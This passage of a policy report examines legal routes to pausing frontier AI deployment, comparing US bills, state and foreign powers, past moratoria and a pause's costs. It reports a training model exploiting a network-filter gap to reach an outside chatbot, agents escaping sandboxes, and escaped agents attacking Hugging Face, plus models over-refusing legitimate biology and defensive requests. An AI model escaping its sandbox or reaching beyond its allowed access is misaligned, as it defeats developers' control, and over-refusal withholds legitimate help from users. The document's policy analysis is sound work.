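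A prohibited model could stay off the market for months. The Under Secretary might take the full 90 days to review it and announce the ban on day 95. If the developer requested a second review that day, the review would end by day 185 and the developer would hear the result by day 190. It could then appeal to the Commerce Secretary, who would have another 90 days, so the final answer might come on day 280. The Under Secretary would have to explain the ban, but could base it only on the listed weapons and cyber risks. A model that was likely to escape its developer's control could not be banned for that reason unless the danger could be described as one of the listed risks. The bill also allowed a year for designing the evaluation and writing the regulations, so a pause would have had no working review to interrupt until then. The bill lapsed about two weeks after its introduction, when that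 Congress ended.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is faster and stronger. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a developer's work on a model, its deployment or its internal use. A provisional order would lapse after about 45 days, and a final order would generally last up to 90 days and be renewable, according to PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker. Together, the two orders could last up to about 135 days before the first renewal. The developer could demand an expedited hearing where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

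The Secretary could not use this power for a general pause. An order requires an imminent catastrophic risk, which the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines as one that is "present or impending". A government that wants time to review its rules is usually worried about risks it does not yet understand, and it could not truthfully say that every new model on the market poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, wants officials to have tools to act before a catastrophe is imminent.

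The Act might even make a pause harder to impose. According to Trahan's office, the emergency order would be the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could presumably no longer send an export-control letter for that reason. A President who wanted a general pause would need another justification, and developers would reply that Congress had considered the question and allowed only short orders against individual models.

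Anthropic's draft bill is narrower still. Dario Amodei wrote in June that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous. Baker Botts reports that under the draft Anthropic later sent to members of Congress, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and threaten harm on the scale of the FRONTIER Act's catastrophic risk, with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage.

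Anthropic's draft differs in requiring Commerce to convince a judge first. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* adds that the developer could pay them as long as this did not affect their independence. Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents disclosed so far caused damage on that scale. The power could still be useful because the test concerns future harm, but Commerce would be asking a judge to stop a valuable product based on a forecast.

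Much less is known about the talks between Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a summary of Reuters reporting, their bill would create a duty of care for developers and let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. In mid-September the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests. Thune was negotiating as majority leader and Cruz as committee chairman, but their party loses control of the Senate in January.

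Crowell & Moring report that another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown when an AI system causes certain catastrophic incidents. It would not authorize a pause on approvals, because the Secretary could act only after such an incident.

### A pause that Congress imposes itself

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act avoids the problem of individual findings because Congress itself would impose the halt. Once the new department was ready, a developer would need federal approval. Tom's Hardware reports that anyone who developed superintelligence would face 20 years in prison. A legislature could apply the bill's structure to deployment alone. According to Crowell & Moring, Representative Ro Khanna is planning a similar conditional ban on models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

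Legislating the pause directly also avoids the risk that a court will find the agency's delay unlawful. Suppose instead that Congress created a permanent approval system and an agency later announced that it would process no applications for six months. The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to deal with the matters before it within a reasonable time, and it lets a court order action that the agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". If the approval law set a deadline, the developer's case would be easy, because the judge would only have to check whether the agency had missed it. Without a deadline, the agency could argue that a short delay was reasonable while it rewrote its tests, but that argument would weaken each month. An agency that expects to need a pause should therefore ask for the power to impose one when Congress writes the approval law.

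A ban in a statute would still have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Developers' strongest case would be over open weights, because releasing them resembles publishing a document. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech. But a judge might regard weights as closer to a machine than to a text, because programmers read source code to exchange ideas and nobody reads billions of weights. For an online service, the argument would be over whether the answers users receive are speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, though the case was at an early stage and other judges may disagree.

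If the First Amendment does apply, much would depend on the government's reason for withholding approval. Courts are most hostile to licensing systems based on what people want to say. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to act within a short fixed period, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. It later held that content-neutral permit systems need clear standards and access to a court, but not all of the *Freedman* safeguards. A pause triggered by training compute looks content-neutral, but it is less clear that one triggered by a model's ability to explain how to make a pathogen would be, because that test measures the content of the model's answers. The government would argue that it was regulating what the model enables people to do, and that argument would probably succeed for the most dangerous abilities.

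The FRONTIER Act's time limits, hearings and burden on the Secretary resemble the *Freedman* safeguards, and Anthropic's draft follows them even more closely. A general pause with no end date would have none of them. Congress could reduce the risk with a fixed expiry date, published criteria and a quick route to court.

A short pause might end before any court ruled on the speech claim. In the long dispute over export controls on files for 3-D printed guns, the government argued that the remaining constitutional claims were moot because the agency no longer controlled the files (US District Court for the Western District of Texas, *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al*, 2023). Legion's lawsuit against Commerce ended in much the same way. This may be convenient for officials, but nobody knows how a court would rule in the next case.

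As of December 2026, the lack of votes is a bigger obstacle than the Constitution. The Democrats' 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 votes needed to end debate on most bills, and overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the FRONTIER Act was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in mid-September, and that its co-author Jay Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. According to Lau and colleagues, the bill's other author, Lori Trahan, has since been rewriting it and may go ahead without him. The reported changes would expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, but they don't include a general pause.

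### Whether a state could act first

California, New York and Illinois have the strictest AI safety laws in the country, and none requires approval before a release. Under the Illinois act, signed in July, the largest developers must publish safety frameworks, report dangerous incidents and undergo annual outside audits, according to NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to have safety protocols and to report incidents within 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

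Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market, so a joint pause would cost developers a great deal even if they kept selling everywhere else. The idea has some basis, since California's 18 November recommendations for new safety legislation include ways for the state to respond to emergencies, as Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

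No federal statute currently clearly bars a state from pausing approvals. Developers would argue that one state was regulating the whole country's commerce. The Supreme Court took a narrow view of that argument in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, most of which were raised in other states. A state pause would have a fair chance of surviving in court if it treated local and outside developers alike and applied only to access within the state.

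Congress could close this route fully or partly, depending on the bill. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic risk, almost certainly including a deployment pause. Trahan's revision would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, so a stricter state pause might survive. The earlier Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have blocked state laws on model development for three years but left states their authority over deployment and use. A state could have defended a pause on release under that wording, although developers would have argued that a release ban is really a rule about model development.

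### Powers in the European Union and China

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. No American agency clearly holds a similar power over individual models. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could impose these fines from 2 August 2026. The provider can challenge them before the EU's Court of Justice.

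The Commission can make such a request where it is "necessary and appropriate", which is a looser test than imminent catastrophe. It may first open a structured dialogue with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. But the Act has no approval step for general-purpose models. A provider whose model passes the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations must notify the Commission within two weeks, but it can release the model without waiting for an answer. The Commission could send requests to several providers, but it would need reasons for each, and a review of its own rules would be a weak reason. A general European pause would therefore require new legislation, as it would in the United States.

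China already has a process that officials could use to withhold approval. Under its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before offering the public a service capable of influencing opinion or mobilising people. Although this is legally only a filing, in practice companies submit test results and wait for the Cyberspace Administration of China to accept them. The agency publishes lists of the services that have passed. If it stopped accepting filings, new public chatbots would stop appearing, and a developer would be unlikely to persuade a Chinese court to intervene.

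Even so, the filing process is poorly suited to pausing high-capability models. The measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory's staff could keep using a new model and the laboratory could still offer it abroad. The assessment concentrates on forbidden content, such as material that threatens state power, rather than on skill at hacking or biology. It also has no compute threshold, so unless officials sorted the filings by capability, a freeze would delay a small company's customer-service bot along with the country's most powerful model.

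## Setting the length of the pause and how it ends

Legislators who pause approvals must also decide what will end the pause. They have used or proposed four triggers: a calendar date, the completion of a study, the creation of a regulator and the passage of further laws. Each lets different people prolong the pause, and a developer with a finished model may care more about who can prolong it than about how long its sponsors expect it to last.

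The simplest way to limit a pause is to set an end date. WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026) reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a five-year ban on toys with built-in AI chatbots on 24 November 2026. Toymakers know when they can sell these toys again, and no official has to declare the ban over. But the date will arrive whether or not anyone has found out how to make the toys safe, and it is hard to predict what chatbots will be like in five years.

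If the pause ends when officials finish a study, it lasts as long as they take to learn what they wanted to know and write it up, and they lose little by being late.

The third kind of ending, in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, depends on a new department being ready, so anyone who can obstruct the department can prolong the halt. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but Senate opposition left it without a director until January 2012, and until then it could not use some of its powers over non-bank lenders. That delay suited the industry, whereas delay under a pause would suit people who wanted AI stopped for good, and they could cause it by cutting the department's budget or blocking the appointment of its head.

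The end of a pause is hardest to predict when it depends on further laws being passed. *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers* (Urwin, 2026) describes a Maryland bill that would have halted new data centres until the state passed "certain legislation" on where they get their power. S. 4214, Sanders's construction bill, would also tie the end of a halt to further laws, but nationally.

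### A freeze with no date

The U.S. Senate text of S. 4214 contains no expiry date. Construction and upgrades could resume only after Congress had passed one or more laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
- public policy prevents AI from displacing workers;
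- AI companies share the wealth they generate with the American people;
- new or upgraded data centres do not raise anyone's utility bills;
- they do not worsen climate change or harm the environment;
- the communities they affect can approve or reject them;
- they receive no government subsidy;
- they create union jobs with strong labour standards.

One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly.

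The word "ensure" is hard to satisfy. Congress could fund retraining or tax automation, but it could not guarantee that no one loses a job to AI, so on a strict reading the freeze might never end. In practice, a later Congress could end it at any time with a one-line repeal. The list therefore works more as a statement of what the sponsors want in return for lifting the freeze than as a legal test. The requirement that a law expressly end the freeze does have legal force, because without it a builder could argue that some ordinary AI safety law had already done so.

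The bill is strong mainly because the freeze continues if Congress does nothing. Lifting it would require the approval of both chambers and the President, so 41 senators could keep it in place by refusing to end debate. If it instead expired on a fixed date, 41 senators could block an extension in the same way.

A pause that ends only when a condition is met can last for decades. In 1976 California barred new nuclear power stations until its energy commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level waste. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*. The federal government still has no permanent repository for that waste, and the condition remains unmet after half a century.

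S. 4214 would also require the Commerce Secretary to block exports of computing hardware for AI use to any country without comparable laws. The bill's express ending for the construction pause would not lift this restriction, so even after American construction resumed, a buyer in such a country would have to wait for its own legislature to pass comparable laws.

A deployment pause needs ending conditions based on the reasons for imposing it, such as finished rules on testing. It presupposes an approval system, so the first condition on the list would be met on the first day. The conditions about utility bills and union jobs have nothing to do with whether a particular model is safe to release.

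### What happened to earlier pauses

Governments have paused approvals of many other things, and those pauses are a better guide to timing than unpassed bills. The table also includes the government's suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 and a pause OpenAI imposed on itself.

| Pause | Start | Stated purpose | Planned length | Actual length | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US deepwater drilling | 28 May 2010 | Safety rules after the Deepwater Horizon disaster | Six months | Four and a half months, with a 20-day gap | Interior Secretary lifted it early |
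| Singapore data centres | 2019 | Limit demand for power and land | None announced | About three years | Government invited a few applications |
| New York cryptocurrency mining | 22 November 2022 | Study mining at fossil-fuel power plants | Two years | Two years | Expired with the study unfinished |
| US gas exports | 26 January 2024 | Update economic and climate studies | Until the update was done | Just under a year | New President restarted approvals |
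| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June 2026 | National security | "Until further notice" | 18 days | Commerce withdrew its letter |
| New York data centres | 14 July 2026 | Study environmental effects | About a year | Still running | None yet |
| OpenAI's most capable models | 20 September 2026 | Repair a security gap | Until repaired and tested | 11 days | OpenAI restarted training |

The drilling moratorium left the fullest court record. The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010. On 28 May Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month halt to drilling in water deeper than 500 feet, which idled 33 rigs. Hornbeck Offshore Services, a company whose boats supplied the rigs, sued him. On 22 June Judge Martin Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the moratorium in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar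 et al* (2010).

Feldman accepted that the evidence supported new safety rules, but not that one rig's failure justified stopping all the others. According to the law digest ELR's *Hornbeck Offshore Servs. v. Salazar* (2010), he found no sign that Salazar had weighed safety against the policy of developing offshore leases or considered any alternative. He called the moratorium "blanket, generic, [and] indeed punitive", as quoted in Jenner & Block's *Court Grants Preliminary Injunction Blocking Deepwater Oil Drilling Moratorium* (2010). The government's position was also weaker because eight people who had advised on or reviewed its safety report disowned the six-month halt. In a legal commentary on the case, Feinberg quotes their view that the halt would "not measurably reduce risk further".

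On 8 July, an appeals court refused to reinstate the moratorium, ELR reports. Four days later, Salazar issued a second one, this time setting out what officials would do during the pause, including assessing the equipment available to contain another blowout and collecting evidence on what had caused the first. The new suspensions would last until 30 November, or until he decided that drilling could proceed safely, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Secretary Salazar Issues New Suspensions to Guide Safe Pause on Deepwater Drilling* (2010). In February 2011, Feldman held the department in contempt for issuing the second moratorium. The appeals court disagreed, but not until 27 November 2012, according to ELR, more than two years after drilling had become legal again.

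Michael Bromwich, who ran the offshore regulator, held eight public forums that summer and recommended on 1 October that Salazar lift the suspension completely. Salazar did so on 12 October, about seven weeks early. His stated reasons were the new drilling regulations and the industry's safety work, according to JURIST's *US government lifts deepwater drilling moratorium* (2010). Each operator first had to show that it could get containment equipment quickly after a blowout, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Salazar* announcement.

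The regulator issued its first permit for a well of the suspended kind on 28 February 2011, 139 days after the moratorium officially ended. The moratorium itself had lasted 137 days, so a company that planned around the official end date would have been wrong by about the length of the whole pause. Earlier in February, in *Ensco Offshore v. Salazar*, Feldman had ordered the department to decide five waiting applications within 30 days because the delay was unreasonable.

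Sixteen states also challenged the gas pause in court. In January 2024 the Biden administration had stopped deciding applications to export liquefied natural gas to countries without a free-trade agreement with the United States, while the Energy Department updated its studies of how exports affect prices and the climate. On 1 July Judge James Cain suspended the pause in *Louisiana v. Biden*. The Natural Gas Act favours approval and requires prompt decisions, and Cain did not think the department had explained why it changed its position. Only six months before the pause, it had rejected environmental groups' request for one.

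His ruling did not return approvals to their normal pace, because striking down a pause does not grant anyone a licence. The department approved exports from a plant in Mexico at the end of August but otherwise mostly carried on with the study to which officials had tied the pause, and published it on 17 December. The public was still commenting on the study when Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and ended the pause by ordering the reviews to restart.

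New York's cryptocurrency law did set an end date. It stopped new permits for two years for fossil-fuel power plants that supply on-site cryptocurrency mines, and required the state's environmental department to study the industry. The fixed date gave mining companies certainty, but the freeze ended in November 2024, before the department had finished the study the legislature wanted.

Singapore, by contrast, stopped releasing land for new data centres in 2019 without announcing an end date, and kept the pause for about three years. In July 2022 it invited companies to compete for a small amount of new capacity under strict efficiency standards, and chose four winning bids a year later. As in the Gulf of Mexico, the first approvals came long after officials had declared the pause over. Singapore did use the time to replace its first-come process with a competition, a change that no other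 pause in the table produced.

### New York's freeze and Maine's veto

New York's Executive Order 62, which Governor Hochul signed on 14 July 2026, stops the state's environmental department from issuing discretionary permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. Hochul describes it as a one-year pause, but the order has no fixed deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S.* reports that the pause lasts until the Department of Public Service submits a final environmental impact statement and its findings. The department must first hold a public hearing and take comments.

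In 2022 New York set a date, but the study was not finished by then. The state's 2026 freeze instead lasts until the study is finished. There is good reason to expect a delay. A different department could not finish a study of a single industry's mines in two years, and this one covers the grid, water, air, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. Detailed figures for individual sites are often unavailable or inconsistent. Fengqi You, an engineering professor at Cornell, told Scientific American that getting the data was the hardest part (*Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*).

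Hochul has said the state had 30 pending applications, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* reports that nearly 12 gigawatts of proposed data-centre demand had joined the queue for grid connections by May, more than 8 of them in 2025. Even if many of those proposals are never built, the state will face a backlog when the freeze ends.

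The legislature had passed its own version on 4 June. It would pause permits for one year for data centres of 20 megawatts or more and, unlike Hochul's order, require data centres to produce their own power. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers Hochul's order. Hochul has until the end of December to sign or veto the bill, and by late November she had done neither, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

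Maine almost acted first when its legislature passed L.D. 307, which would have halted new projects of 20 megawatts or more until late 2027 while a council examined their effect on the grid, the environment and electricity prices. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026. In her letter, which Urwin quotes, she called a pause "appropriate" and wrote that she would have signed the bill if it had exempted one project in the town of Jay that had strong local support.

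So a statewide measure failed over one unfinished project, even though the governor shared the measure's purpose. A deployment pause could fail the same way if hospitals or the armed forces were waiting for a company's nearly finished model. Settling a general rule for pending cases before the vote makes such a fight less likely than bargaining over a named exception at the end.

Other states' bills varied widely in how much time they left after the study. Vermont's would have required a report by 15 January 2027 but kept the freeze until July 2030, giving legislators about three and a half years to respond. Georgia's freeze would have lasted one year in total. Neither length is obviously wrong for buildings, but after three and a half years a report on AI models would probably describe systems nobody used any more.

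### How far construction freezes are a guide

These freezes show how governments handle deadlines, pending applications and exemptions, and how slowly they carry out studies. They also show that a pause can be popular. New Yorkers supported Hochul's pause by two to one in an August poll by Siena University.

We can learn much less from them about the effect of withholding a model. A data centre takes years to build, so a year's delay is an inconvenience, and the land and plans keep much of their value. A finished model can lose most of its commercial value in a year because better ones replace it. Users can also switch to a foreign or open-weight model within minutes, whereas a town that blocks a data centre remains without it even if the company builds elsewhere. An inspector can see a building site from the road, but staff who quietly use an unapproved model leave no such trace.

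Environmental reviews also follow an established procedure, with a draft, a hearing, comments and a final statement. Officials reviewing frontier models would have to invent much of their procedure during the pause, so even New York's timetable may be optimistic.

The closest precedent for a deployment pause is the June suspension of Anthropic's models, which *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes as the first government intervention to halt general access to a model. The order stated no condition for ending the suspension. When Lutnick restored some access to Mythos 5, his letter mentioned "significant progress" (Fortune, 2026). He then withdrew the controls altogether, citing his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Another developer could not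 learn from either phrase what it would have to fix.

### OpenAI's eleven days

OpenAI's pause in September had a much clearer ending. On 20 September, a model in training was searching for information about a person in an offline copy of the web. It found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a machine can look up, and used it to reach a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped the run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of those models with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and had itself attacked the system again, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. OpenAI abandoned training of the model involved.

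OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's setup of its own services. OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October. The testing also helped people outside the company, because one of the flaws was in Brotli, a compression tool that many web servers use.

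In guidelines published during the pause, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. By mid-November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was training frontier models without live internet access and required one safety review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release.

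Eleven days was enough because the pause was for repairing one gap that one company had found, and the people repairing it already had all the information. A government reviewing its rules for a whole industry has a broader task and doesn't start with all the information. Its officials could still copy the form of the condition for ending the pause, which specified a defect and a test.

The condition was weak because it set no pass mark for "additional" testing and required no outsider to agree, so OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards,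 but that they had not verified this.

It was also OpenAI's second pause in two months. After the earlier one, which lasted two weeks, OpenAI introduced automated monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, or they must pause the run, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20 per cent of the inference it covered. About a month later, a model got out through a gap in the network. A pause that ends once the known fault is repaired may have to start again when somebody finds another, so a statute should probably allow it to restart without a new vote.

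### How pauses go wrong

The first danger is that companies will rush to get in before the pause starts. None of the pauses in the table clearly caused a rush, partly because several began without warning. New York's order covered every application that officials had not declared complete when Hochul signed it, as PoliticsNY's *New York pauses permits for largest data centers* (2026) explains, so filing that morning would not have helped. By contrast, the state's cryptocurrency law, which legislators passed in June 2022 and Hochul signed in November, exempted applications that companies had filed in between.

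A rush would be worse with AI, because a developer can release a finished model in an afternoon, perhaps after cutting its safety tests short. Officials should watch for a jump in filings, incomplete applications and sudden "preview" launches. The announcement-day cut-off helps only if the government can act at once. A bill is public for months before it becomes law, and punishing a company for a launch that was legal at the time would be unfair and probably unconstitutional. The bill could instead require any model released after the bill was introduced to go through the same review as the others, without penalizing the company for having released it.

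Late studies are the most predictable problem, and the delay usually shows early. New York's order gave the Department of Public Service 60 days, until 12 September, to open its proceeding, according to Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026). A department that misses a first deadline like that is unlikely to make up the time later. The statute should set dates for a draft and a final report and specify what happens if either is late. Extending the pause automatically would reward delay, and letting approvals resume under the old rules would repeat New York's experience with cryptocurrency. The drilling case suggests that approvals should instead resume on the fixed date, under a few temporary conditions that the legislature has already written.

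The government lost the early court rounds over both drilling and gas largely because it could show a problem but not why solving it required stopping everything. Judges will also notice if the government's own experts object, or if the agency recently took the opposite position. An AI agency that cited the Hugging Face incident to justify pausing every frontier model would repeat Salazar's mistake. It should write down the narrower options it considered, such as pausing only models with strong hacking abilities, and explain why they would not work. It should also have the narrowest option ready as a replacement pause, because Salazar needed 20 days to produce his. If Congress imposes the pause, this risk mostly disappears, because courts do not review statutes under the Administrative Procedure Act.

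The last failure is a temporary pause that nobody ends. In the early 1980s Congress began using its annual budget laws to forbid spending on new oil leases off parts of the American coast. No single renewal was a large decision, but Congress repeated and extended the ban until 2008. The pressure to renew is already visible in New York, where 63 per cent of voters told Siena in September that they would not want a data centre near them even after the freeze expires. A warning sign is officials discussing an extension before they have published any draft. A statute can allow only one extension, shorter than the original pause, and require a recorded vote after the agency has named the task it has not finished.

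Past pauses also suggest a realistic length. Salazar's department wrote emergency drilling rules in about four months. The Energy Department spent almost eleven months on its gas study, and two years was too short for New York's cryptocurrency study. Six months is therefore enough to write temporary rules on testing and release, but not to fully review how a country should govern AI. A workable timetable might require draft rules by day 90, a month of public comment, and final temporary rules by day 150. The agency would then have 30 days to prepare to restart approvals, with one 60-day extension if needed. The wider review could continue after approvals resumed.

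Those 30 days matter because of the backlog. Suppose the agency receives four applications a month and can decide five. Six months without decisions would leave 24 applications waiting. Because new ones would keep arriving, the queue would shrink by only one a month and take two years to clear. If officials kept testing during the pause, many of those applications would need little more than a final decision when it ended. If testing also stopped, a developer that applied on the last day of the pause would wait almost five months for a decision, and one that applied a year after the pause ended would wait more than two months.

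## Estimating the cost of the pause and who gains from it

During a deployment pause, users would go without the improvements in the models held back, developers would lose sales, and the people who defend computer systems would have older tools. Published prices allow a rough estimate of part of the users' loss, but any estimate for developers depends on assumptions about their revenue. Nobody has a good way to value a six-month delay in a medical discovery or a security fix.

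### Losses to users and developers

Between 9 and 18 November 2026, four companies released eight models, including new flagships from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). If all eight were above the compute threshold, a pause that began on 1 November would have kept them all off the American market. One was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. A business that sends the model a billion tokens a month and gets 200 million back pays $16,000 instead of $20,000, so each month of delay would have cost it $4,000. The business would also have had to wait for a model that is up to 30 per cent faster and, by Anthropic's count, blocks about 55 per cent fewer legitimate requests.

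The business would have lost less if Anthropic had cut the price of the old model during the pause, but Anthropic would have had little reason to do so with no new rivals arriving.

Developers' losses are harder to estimate. A developer with an assumed revenue of $5 billion a month would keep most of it, because customers could keep using existing models. If the pause cost the company 5 per cent of its monthly revenue in the first month, 10 per cent in the second and so on, as its products fell further behind what it would otherwise have sold, it would lose $1.5 billion over three months, $5.25 billion over six and $19.5 billion over twelve. The revenue and the 5 per cent are both guesses, but whenever the monthly loss grows steadily like this, doubling the length of the pause nearly quadruples the total loss. Some of this money would stay with customers or go to competitors, so the economy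 would lose less than the developer.

A deployment pause that leaves existing models on sale would be less disruptive than the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, when businesses lost models they were already using. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned businesses that the export controls could also apply to internal tools and autonomous agents that sent data to the models automatically.

The June case shows a cost that could follow a pause. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Fable 5 came back with extra guardrails that sent some cybersecurity questions to a weaker model, and that users complained it refused basic biology questions and handled fewer coding tasks. An agency that has spent six months thinking about risks may well attach similar conditions to its first approvals.

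Medical benefits are the hardest to estimate and could be the largest. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a new model would lead to a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year, delaying the treatment by six months would mean 5,000 more deaths. A six-month pause would cause a shorter delay if researchers could make some of the same progress with existing models. Exemptions for defence and safety research would not help hospital laboratories, so a government that wanted to avoid delaying treatments would need to add one for medical research.

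### Defensive tools held back

Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before their users receive the update. An attacker can read the fix, work out the flaw, and attack users who don't have the update yet. In October, researchers used GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, to turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each, according to *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI. A pause on new deployments would not affect GLM 5.3, because anyone can already download it.

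Defenders would meanwhile have to keep using older models. TecAdmin reports that Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers only to verified organisations, found 10.2 per cent more vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 5.5 in the company's test of rediscovering known flaws. At that rate, a team that finds 100 flaws with the older model would find about 110 with the newer one, and an attacker might find the other ten first. Missing one release would be a modest loss, though one of those ten flaws could be in software that millions of people use.

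Guardrails, like a pause on approvals, can keep defenders from using good tools. When OpenAI's escaped agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the platform sought help from closed models, but their guardrails blocked the requests, so it used a GLM model instead, according to *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, an article in the Japanese technology outlet @IT. A permit to supply defenders would not have helped Hugging Face unless the developer had also relaxed those guardrails.

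### Who would gain

A pause most clearly benefits whichever company released a strong model just before it. If the government had announced a pause on the evening of 9 November, Anthropic would already have had Fable 5.2 on sale. Google would have had to withhold Gemini 4 Carbon, which it released the next day, and OpenAI would have had to withhold GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released eight days later at the same price as Fable 5.2. That timing would have been worth a great deal to Anthropic, although it would not have had a monopoly, because customers could still have used older Google and OpenAI models.

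A start-up with no approved model would be in the worst position, because it would have to pay its staff and rent its chips with nothing to sell. In *Bernie Sanders's AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams*, Mittal, a former Republican congressional staffer, compares a pause to India's License Raj, the permit system under which large firms hired lawyers, cultivated officials and survived while small ones stayed small. Mittal expects the largest AI companies to help write the definitions because regulators depend on their expertise. The comparison fits a permanent approval system better than a six-month halt, since the License Raj did its damage over decades. But a deployment pause requires an approval system, and a company that had helped officials rewrite the rules would have an advantage when approvals resumed.

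Foreign developers would gain too, and how much depends on where the pause applies. If it bans only access within the United States, American developers could still sell their new models abroad, but American customers would have to wait. If it bans all access, Chinese companies could sell to customers in Europe, India or Brazil without competition from new American models.

Many customers are already willing to switch. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects developers to hundreds of models, Chinese models' share of enterprise use rose from 4.5 per cent at the start of 2025 to 63 per cent in the first week of July 2026, @IT reports. OpenRouter's users are unusually ready to change models, so the share elsewhere is probably much lower. Governments may switch too. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that countries that see Washington limit access to the best models have a strong incentive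 to build their own or find less restrictive partners.

### The gap between open and closed models

A pause would hold back the leading closed models while open-weight models from abroad kept improving. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model, and Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

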